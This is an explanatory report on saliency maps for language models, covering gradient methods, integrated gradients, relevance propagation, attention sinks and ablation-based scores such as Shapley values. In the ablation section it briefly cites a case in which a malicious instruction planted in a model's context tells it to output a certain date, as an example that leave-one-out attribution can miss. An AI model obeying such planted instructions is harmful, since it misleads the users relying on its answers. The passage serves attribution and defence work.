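# Saliency maps for language models: showing which inputs drive a single prediction

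## What does a saliency map say about a prediction?

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it drove one prediction of a model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and people display the map as a picture with the influential regions highlighted. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and predicts, and the map shows the prompt with the more influential tokens shaded more heavily.

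The typical user is a developer looking for the cause of an error. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed maps for errors that small, openly released Qwen3 models made on benchmarks in instruction following, mathematics, coding and long multi-step tasks. The maps were informative for only some of the errors. Such maps are hard to read partly because the procedures that produce them, called attribution methods, do not all measure the same thing.

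### From tokens to a prediction

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called the token's embedding. The model first looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt, which turns the text into a sequence of vectors. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each layer as adding an update to the vector at every position. Part of the update brings in information from earlier positions through the attention mechanism, and part comes from processing the position on its own.

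After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a second table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, which is why only the differences between logits are meaningful, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

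To write a longer text, the model appends the predicted token to the prompt and runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 predictions, and each can have its own saliency map because each has its own probabilities. The inputs to later predictions include the model's own earlier output.

Many methods work with a word's embedding because it can move by any amount in any direction, whereas a word such as "hate" can't change slightly. These methods compute scores for the numbers in the embedding, then combine those scores into a single score per token.

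### One prediction, and where the idea came from

Saliency maps for neural networks come from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented two ways to examine a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first used no actual photograph and generated an artificial image that made the score for a class as high as possible. This image shows what the network has learned about the class in general. The second produced a saliency map, which ranked the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on the score of a class.

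A saliency map is evidence about a model's prediction for one input. If a map highlights "not" in one film review, the word may still have little effect on the same model's prediction for the next. Bau Lab's teaching page *Salience Maps* lists this among the drawbacks of maps made by covering up parts of an image, since they analyse one image at a time and don't generalise beyond it. A claim about the model as a whole has to be based on many maps.

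Simonyan and his colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for small changes to a given photograph it behaves approximately like a linear function. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for all pixels at once. In the resulting maps, the brightest pixels tended to lie on the object. Simonyan and his colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects and had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan's network was trained without any information about where the objects were in its images.

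In a second tradition in computer vision, researchers slid a grey patch over the photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed with the patch's position.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the gradient approach to text, using word vectors instead of pixels as the basic units. Their sentiment classifiers were tiny by today's standards, with 60 numbers per word. For "I hate the movie", "hate" scored high in all three networks they tried. They also trained a network to repeat a sentence. When it produced "hate", the region around "hate" in the source sentence had the most influence. But when it produced "boring" later in the sentence, the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", had more influence than "boring" in the source.

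For some years, many researchers read attention weights as explanations instead, because the network already computes them and they give one number per token. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) objected that an attention weight reflects a single point in the computation, where the vector at each position may already contain information from other tokens. Saliency methods usually follow the whole path from the input embeddings to the output.

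### Three questions behind one score

A toy model takes two inputs and computes f = 3a + b. At a = 0.1 and b = 2, the output is 2.3. Which input matters more?

| | Value | Gradient | Contribution to the output | Drop in output if set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A small change in a moves the output three times as far as the same change in b, so a ranks first by gradient. The contribution measures how much of the 2.3 came from each input, and b ranks first by contribution, by a wide margin. The last column shows the effect of removing an input entirely, which for this rule agrees with the contributions.

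Two different rankings of the same inputs can both be correct. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so a spare dollar should go into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Without a label, a list of scores could show either where to invest next or where the money came from.

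Sensitivity is the right measure when the concern is small errors. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies gradients to the Lorenz system, a model of chaotic motion whose path circles two lobes, and finds the highest scores between the lobes, where a tiny disturbance can send the path to the other side. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who want to explain a prediction usually want to know the effect of an input's presence. Bastings and Filippova agree for text, because a model can be sensitive at some position in the sentence, but whether the word there was important depends on the actual vector at that position.

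In a nonlinear model, an input's contribution to the output can differ from the effect of removing that input. Suppose a model adds inputs a and b but caps the result at 1, and both inputs equal 1. The output is 1. Both gradients are zero because the sum is well above the cap, so a small change to either input has no effect. Removing either input alone also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A method that divides the output between the inputs would give each of them 0.5. A sentiment classifier could easily behave this way on a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful". Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give a similar example in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. No single pixel is needed to recognise a bicycle, but removing all the pixels of a wheel makes recognition much harder.

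In general, no method can give one set of scores that serves every purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret studied networks that behave as one linear rule in each region of the input space, and proved that no saliency map can have both of the following properties in general. The first is that the scores within a region depend only on the rule that applies there, as a measure of sensitivity would. The second is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input together, as a full account of contributions would allow. For example, if we change the rule above to f = 3a + b + 5, the gradients are still 3 and 1, so they omit the constant 5 needed to recover the output.

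Papers use the terms inconsistently. Bastings and Filippova reserve "saliency" for the effect of an input on the prediction and contrast it with sensitivity, whereas the geoscience paper defines saliency as the gradient and treats it as a kind of sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues call gradients "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows their usage and warns that other work uses the two words differently. This report uses "saliency map" for all of these, so it is safest to check the formula behind any particular map.

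### Compared with what?

Setting b to 0 in the example was a choice of baseline, a neutral input against which we measure the effect of the real one. Contributions and removals both need a baseline. Suppose b is nearly always close to 2, so we use its typical value, 1.9, as its baseline and keep a's at 0. Measured from there, b accounts for 0.1 of the change in the output and a for 0.3, so a ranks first again, even though the rule and the input haven't changed.

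Text has no obvious equivalent of the black or grey patch that at least looks like an absence in an image. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual candidates: a vector of zeros, the average of all embeddings, or the embedding of a special token that stands for a masked or unknown word. Each reflects a different assumption about what the model's input would have been without the word.

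### Faithful and plausible

The same paper shows how much methods can disagree about a single sentence. It applied four common methods to a classifier's prediction of whether a line from a film review was positive or negative. One method scored tokens by the size of the gradient and ranked "eastwood" highest. Another multiplied the gradient by the input and ranked "eastwood" lowest, as did a method that fits a simple model to altered copies of the sentence. The fourth, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, ranked it in the middle. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the size of a gradient has no sign and the other scores do. But all four maps look like explanations, and a developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with positive or negative reviews could not tell from this example whether it had.

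The map that makes the most sense to a reader may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with the words that human annotators marked. A map can score high on that comparison even if it has nothing to do with the model.

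Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who see these maps would learn when to trust the model, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight would be false as a statement about what the model used. Unfaithful maps could have serious consequences in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a sensible-looking map may believe that the map gives the model's reasons. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because they would have to know already how the model reached its output, in which case they would not need the map.

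Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and even between inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their proposal for a much newer kind of explanation.

### What the scores leave out

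Even a faithful saliency map shows only which inputs drove a prediction, not what operation the model performed on them. For example, if a and b both equal 2, adding them and multiplying them both give 4. A method that divides the output evenly between inputs with identical roles assigns 2 to each input in both cases, so the two maps are identical. Removing one input would distinguish the operations, since it leaves 2 under addition and 0 under multiplication. But when many inputs interact in groups, one number per input is not enough to record the interactions, as Ancona and colleagues point out.

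Such interactions are common in language. Li and colleagues gave their classifiers the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest of the three networks, the map highlighted the second clause and gave "I hate the movie" no credit. Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and "though the plot is interesting" alone positive, so it must have relied on the first clause and discounted the second. Li and colleagues attribute the misleading map to the gradient, which they regard as only a rough approximation in strongly nonlinear cases. A better method might have highlighted "hate", but it would still have given "though" a single number, which cannot show that one clause overrode another.

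Bastings and Filippova concede that a set of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". Bastings and colleagues ask how easily a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, such as a rule that depends on a certain kind of phrase appearing in a certain position. Researchers who want to know how a network computes an output look for circuits, the paths through its internal components that produce that output. According to Tan and colleagues, some of those techniques need carefully matched pairs of prompts, and others need a second trained network and usually work only on short texts. Prompts for the long multi-step tasks in their own study averaged about 12,000 tokens.

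## How do gradients and relevance rules score tokens?

Anyone who has a model's weights can score every token of a prompt with one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass produces the prediction, and the backward pass gives the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to every number in every token's embedding. A longer prompt makes each pass slower but does not add passes, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes a new forward pass for every token. People who use a model through a company's website usually can't apply these methods, because the company keeps the weights private.

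### From a vector to one number

The gradient for one token has as many numbers as the token's embedding, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One way to combine them into a single score is a norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, for example by adding up the absolute values of its numbers. The other common option is gradient × input, which multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products:

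score = x₁ · ∂logit/∂x₁ + x₂ · ∂logit/∂x₂ + …

This sum is a linear estimate of how much the logit would fall if the embedding were set to zero. Gradient × input therefore uses a zero baseline, even though the user never chooses one.

With embeddings of only two numbers, three tokens might have these scores:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm (sum of absolute values) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
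| A | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (−1, −0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| C | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The norm ranks A first and C last. Gradient × input ranks C first and, if we ignore the signs, reverses the norm's order. The negative score for B means B lowers the logit, which a norm cannot show because it is never negative. But signed products can also cancel. The two numbers in A's embedding contribute 2 and −2, so A gets the same score as a token with no effect.

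*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the norm with gradient × input on about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each sentence has one to four nouns of the wrong number between the subject and the verb, so a good map should pick out the subject. A map scored 1 if the subject ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. For BERT-base, a model that fills in masked words, the norm averaged 0.718 and gradient × input 0.316, against 0.149 for random scores. For Llama-3.2-1B, gradient × input did better than the norm, averaging 0.407 against 0.366, but neither was far above the 0.326 for random scores.

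The signs of the scores were not much help either. Arras and colleagues checked how often the subject had a positive score and the other tokens had zero or negative scores. The best result across all methods and their six models was 0.608, compared with about 0.5 for random signs.

### When the gradient is zero

Suppose a model's output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays level:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

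The output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, as it was for the capped sum in the previous section, so gradient × input is also 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

score = (1/n) · [∇f(x + noise₁) + … + ∇f(x + noiseₙ)]

It is meant to smooth out gradients that jump around between nearby inputs, and it helps with saturation only if the noise reaches past the edge of the plateau. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes x below 1 in about 2.3% of copies, so the expected score is 0.023. A standard deviation of 1 raises the expected score to 0.16. The user has to choose the noise level, and nothing in the model determines which level is right.

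Integrated gradients, also from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies by the distance between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives a score of 1. Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Four steps would be enough here, because the gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 0.5. A real network needs a forward and a backward pass for every step.

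The score of 1 equals f(2) − f(0). In general, with enough steps, the scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so they depend on the baseline. If we start from 1.5 instead of 0, the whole path lies on the plateau and the score is 0. Another problem with text is that the points between a zero vector and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word, and the model never saw such inputs in training.

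A score of 0 from integrated gradients doesn't mean that the model would ignore any change to that input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the function max(0, a + b − 2), the baseline a = b = −1 and the input a = b = 0. The output is 0 all along the path from baseline to input, so a and b both score 0, although raising a to 2.1 would lift the output to 0.1. The paper presents this as a failure of integrated gradients, but 0 is correct for a method that measures contributions, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input.

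The averaging seems to be worth the extra computation on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A method's combined score is higher when the model keeps its answer with only the top-ranked tokens intact and loses it when those tokens are zeroed.

| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
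|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |

The plain gradient did no better than chance on two of the three tasks. Averaged attention weights beat every gradient method on all three, which counts against the view that attention weights are poor explanations. The test replaces embeddings with zero vectors, so it probably favours methods that measure from a zero baseline.

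### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced for images in 2015, starts from the logit itself and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, until it reaches the tokens. The basic rule for a linear layer gives each input a share of an output's relevance in proportion to what the input contributed:

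Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢ · wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to output j, zⱼ is the output's value, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to that output. The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero.

Take a layer with inputs 2 and 1 and two outputs. The first output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the second is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Suppose that relevance of 5 has arrived at the first output and 2 at the second. If we leave out ε, the division goes as follows:

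| | From output 1 | From output 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 6/5 × 5 = 6 | 2/4 × 2 = 1 | 7 |
| Input 2 | −1/5 × 5 = −1 | 2/4 × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, a property called conservation. The second input's total is 0 because two opposite effects cancel out, as they did for token A.

The constant ε matters when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99.9, the output is only 0.1, and without ε the rule would assign them 1,000 and −999 times the output's relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. The formula for a linear layer follows if the chosen point is zero and each input's relevance is proportional to its term in the expansion.

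Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, which receives part of the relevance. Token scores therefore add up to the logit only if the biases are zero. For simple nonlinear functions, such as max(0, z), the usual rule passes relevance through unchanged.

Relevance rules can fail under saturation even when they conserve relevance. Suppose we build f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) as a small network and apply these rules at x = 2. The max function outputs 0, so the final 1 comes entirely from a bias, and x gets no relevance.

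### Why attention needs its own rules

The linear rule assumes that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input. The attention output at each position is a weighted sum of value vectors from that position and earlier ones. The model computes each weight by comparing the query vector at the output position with the key vector at the value vector's position. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both come from the prompt.

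For easy arithmetic, suppose an attention weight a = 2 multiplies a value b = 3 to give an output of 6. Gradient × input assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to a and 2 × 3 = 6 to b, for a total of 12, twice the output. Ali and colleagues (2022) solved this by treating the attention weight as a constant, so the value gets all 6. The map then shows what information the model moved but gives no credit to the tokens that determined where it attended. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) assigns 3 to each factor and passes the attention weight's share back to the query and key vectors.

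To get there, it has to pass through softmax, which turns the raw comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Softmax breaks the logic of proportional shares because its outputs are not zero when its inputs are. Two inputs of 0 give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and neither input can account for them. AttnLRP assigns input i the relevance

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is the input, sᵢ is the softmax output and the R terms on the right are the relevances of the outputs. For inputs 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 disappears, much as if a bias had absorbed it. Inputs of 12 and 10 would give the same softmax outputs, but the rule would assign them about 1.43 and −1.19. The total stays at 0.24, and the split depends on where zero happens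 to lie.

Normalization layers cause a different problem because their gradient × input scores add up to zero. These layers rescale a vector to a standard size. For the vector (3, 4), one common version divides by the root mean square, about 3.54, and outputs (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, 0.85, gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54. The scores cancel out for any vector because scaling all its numbers up or down together doesn't change the output. Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear and changes the scores to 0.85 and 0. AttnLRP keeps this solution.

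### One backward pass

Software could apply all these rules explicitly, layer by layer, but a shortcut is to compute gradient × input and change only the nonlinear parts. In a linear layer without ε, gradient × input already gives the same scores as the relevance rule. If each output's relevance is its value times its gradient, the rule reduces to multiplying each of an input's weights by the corresponding output's gradient, adding the products to get the input's gradient, and multiplying that by the input's value.

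For a product ab, Arras and colleagues replace the layer with

½ab + ½ab (held constant)

The value is still ab, so the prediction does not change. The backward pass ignores the half that the software holds constant, which halves both gradients. Gradient × input then gives half the relevance to each factor, as AttnLRP requires. Holding the divisor constant implements the normalization rule. The softmax rule needs no change because it is the same as gradient × input. An ordinary backward pass through the modified network, followed by one multiplication by the inputs, gives the full AttnLRP map. Arras and colleagues found this method 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT-base, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

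These modifications still depend on the network's design, and the original AttnLRP software needs an altered copy of each supported model. Lee and Millan Arias define rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and apply them to the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients. This record omits some values that the rules need. For example, a rule needs a and b to split relevance between the terms of a + b, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient is 1 for both terms. Their system postpones the split until it has recovered the missing values from elsewhere in the record. It covered 99.92% of 31,465 recorded operations across 15 model designs.

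Jantsch and colleagues' own method also uses one forward and one backward pass, and it treats softmax the same way AttnLRP does. It scored 28.09, 74.78 and 30.17 on their three tasks, higher than every method in the table above, but they did not include AttnLRP in that comparison.

| Method | Passes for one map | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | The norm |
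| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing |
| SmoothGrad | n forward, n backward | Noise level, number of copies, how to combine each vector |
| Integrated gradients | n forward, n backward | Baseline, number of steps |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | The rule for each type of layer |

### No single winner

The papers that introduced relevance propagation for transformers, AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit each reported that their own method gave the best results. ALTI-Logit uses two forward passes, splits the logit into the updates that each layer added, and traces the attention updates back to tokens. It does not trace back the updates from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Arras and colleagues were the first to compare ALTI-Logit directly with the other two methods, using their test of subjects and verbs. The values below are the average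 reciprocal ranks of the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| Relevance propagation (constant attention weights) | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it came third, behind the older rule it was meant to improve on. The same methods won on larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between the model families, whose components are mostly similar. Two of them, Lapuschkin and Samek, had helped develop AttnLRP, which if anything makes its weak result on GPT-2 more credible.

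The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb relied on the subject. That is reasonable when every noun between the subject and the verb has the wrong number, though the model could still use cues from other words. The test also covers only a narrow grammatical task. For a new model, the results in the table are a reason to try AttnLRP and at least one alternative, but they give little reason to trust gradient × input.

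### Relevance for position

The sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a transformer needs position information to tell them apart reliably. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of relevance propagation count only the word's share of the relevance and lose the position's share. Bakish and colleagues use the ordinary rule for addition, which splits relevance in proportion to each part's contribution. If the position contributes 1, the word contributes 3 and there is 8 relevance to split, the position receives 2 and the word 6.

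Most recent models, including Llama, instead rotate the query and key vectors in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys. They add up this positional relevance over all layers and combine it with the word's AttnLRP score.

They tested the result by masking tokens in order of relevance and measuring the error in the model's output, where lower is better. On Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, positional relevance reduced the error from 7.629 to 6.521 in one version of the test. On Llama 3 8B, the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 for multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 for predicting the next token of Wikipedia text.

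The most striking result was on Tiny-LLaMA, where the full method cut the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915. Positional relevance alone reduced it further, to 3.918. The paper's text reports a 51.41% gain for the full method on this model, but that figure is for the position-only version. In the other version of the test, the full method was slightly worse than AttnLRP on Tiny-LLaMA, with an error of 4.082 against 4.030.

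AttnLRP does seem to miss something useful, but the meaning of the extra score is less clear. A high positional score for "man" could reflect the word's position more than the word itself, and the combined map doesn't separate the two. The last step also sums only positive relevance, so the finished map loses the conservation property that motivated the method.

### Second derivatives

A second derivative measures how quickly the gradient changes. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2, so it reveals an effect that the gradient misses. Pramanik and colleagues built HETA on this idea. It scores token i as

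scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (0.5 · Sᵢ + 0.5 · Iᵢ)

The first factor, Mᵢ, follows attention from the token to the position of the prediction and accounts for the size of the value vectors. It is zero if no attention path connects the two positions. Sᵢ measures the second derivatives of the target token's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full table of second derivatives is too large to compute, so HETA estimates its magnitude by multiplying it by random vectors. Iᵢ measures how much the model's probabilities change when HETA masks the token. All three factors are zero or positive, so HETA cannot show that a token counted against the prediction.

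Pramanik and colleagues present second derivatives as a remedy for flat regions, but they do not solve saturation. On the plateau of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the first and second derivatives are both 0, and the same is true of their own example with a + b − 2. On a smooth plateau, such as ln(1 + eᶻ) at z = −10, both derivatives are about 0.000045. Masking can detect an effect there because it makes a large change to the input. Their second-derivative estimate also uses only derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it leaves out interactions between tokens such as "not" and "good".

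The experiments partly fit this reading. Pramanik and colleagues compared the top-scoring tokens with words labeled as evidence for an answer, measuring the overlap with an F1 score from 0 to 1. Second derivatives alone scored 0.68, masking alone 0.82, and the full method 0.89. But replacing the second derivatives in the full method with squared gradients lowered F1 to 0.81, so the second derivatives do appear to add something. The replacement also cut the run time from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens.

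HETA's main result is harder to accept. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages, each combining an irrelevant story segment with a science segment that contained the answer. They scaled each map to a total of 1, then subtracted the score on the story from the score on the evidence. For a method without negative scores, the difference cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA on four models and up to 3.78 for the best competitor. Some other calculation must have produced these numbers, and until someone identifies it, the size of HETA's lead means little. The labels called human annotations in one table came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The main comparison also left out AttnLRP, which needs only two passes, while HETA masks every token separately and computes second derivatives.

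### First tokens and special tokens

In many saliency maps of language models, the highest score falls on a token that means nothing, such as the marker for the beginning of the text. This happens because softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so an attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in each layer) has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Every later position can attend to the first token, and models learn to send the spare weight there. Researchers call a token that collects such weight an attention sink. Separators and other special tokens can also be attention sinks, and if a prompt has no opening marker, the first ordinary word may become one.

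A large attention weight on a sink need not move much information. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the other token contributes one of length 0.2. A map of attention weights alone would still highlight the sink. This is why HETA multiplies attention by the size of the value vectors, which would favor the other token here.

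If the sink were removed, the second token's attention weight would grow from 0.1 to 1, and the head's output would become ten times as large as that token's original contribution. The model depends on the sink to keep the head's output small, so a method that masks tokens may give the sink a high score that is faithful to the model but unrelated to the content of the prompt. Decomposition methods can also disagree about the sink. In the five Llama-3.2-1B examples that Arras and colleagues inspected, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the beginning-of-text marker and the subject, whereas AttnLRP concentrated on the subject.

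Many people exclude special tokens from a map, and the effect depends on when they do it. Suppose the opening marker scores 8 and three words score 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the shading is relative to the highest score, the highest-scoring word gets only 15% of the full colour and the map looks almost blank. Dropping the marker after calculating the scores makes the words readable and keeps their order, but the remaining scores add up to 2 instead of 10.

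Excluding the marker before the calculation can change the other scores. With integrated gradients, a user can keep the marker in the baseline instead of replacing it with zeros. The marker then scores exactly 0, because its distance from the baseline is 0, and the method measures the words against a prompt in which the sink still works. Jantsch and colleagues similarly never zeroed special tokens in their test of factual completion. Excluding the first position automatically is riskier, because in a prompt without an opening marker, that position may hold a word such as "Not", which the map would then omit.

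## What does removing parts of a prompt show?

The most direct way to find out whether a sentence affected an answer is to delete it and run the model again, which researchers call ablation. This needs no gradients, only the probability that the model gives to its original answer with and without the sentence. The model doesn't write anything new, because software feeds the original answer back to it and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

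Leave-one-out ablation deletes each part of the prompt in turn and restores it before deleting the next. The score of part i is

scoreᵢ = p(answer | whole prompt) − p(answer | prompt without part i)

A context of 100 sentences takes 100 extra forward passes. The scores are easy to interpret because each one measures the effect of an edit a user could make. But they can all be zero even when the prompt clearly determined the answer.

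### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose sentences A and B both give the release date of a television series. The model gives the right date a probability of 0.9 if either sentence is present, and 0.1 if neither is. As with the capped sum in the first section, removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, although removing both would lower the probability by 0.8.

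*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which one text is a malicious instruction to output a certain date and the other is an ordinary statement of the same date. A developer who relied on leave-one-out could easily miss the instruction.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by adding the sentences to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order. A sentence's score is the average rise in probability from adding it.

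| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the full difference between having both sentences and having neither. For n sentences, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_R [|R|! · (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] · [v(R and i) − v(R)]

where R runs over every set of the other sentences and v is the probability of the answer when only those sentences are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in R come before i. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets, so in practice software samples some random orders and averages over those. Each order still takes about one pass per sentence.

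Another solution is to fit a linear surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates how the language model responds to ablations. If a is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is not, and b is defined the same way for B, the best fit to all four subsets is 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b. Each sentence's score is its coefficient, which is again 0.4.

| Sentences present | Actual probability | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
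| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Every prediction from the fit is off by 0.2, and one is an impossible probability. No choice of weights would fix this, because a sum can't express "either one is enough".

The opposite case arises when the model has to combine two facts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob, and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with both texts and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares the scores each text would get in the two cases and adds a method that tests each text alone against an empty context.

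| Method | Either text is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each text alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear fit | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values and the linear fit never miss a text here, but they give the same scores in both cases. A score of 0.4 doesn't show whether deleting A would change the answer, but leave-one-out does. Running leave-one-out and the single-text test together would distinguish the two cases.

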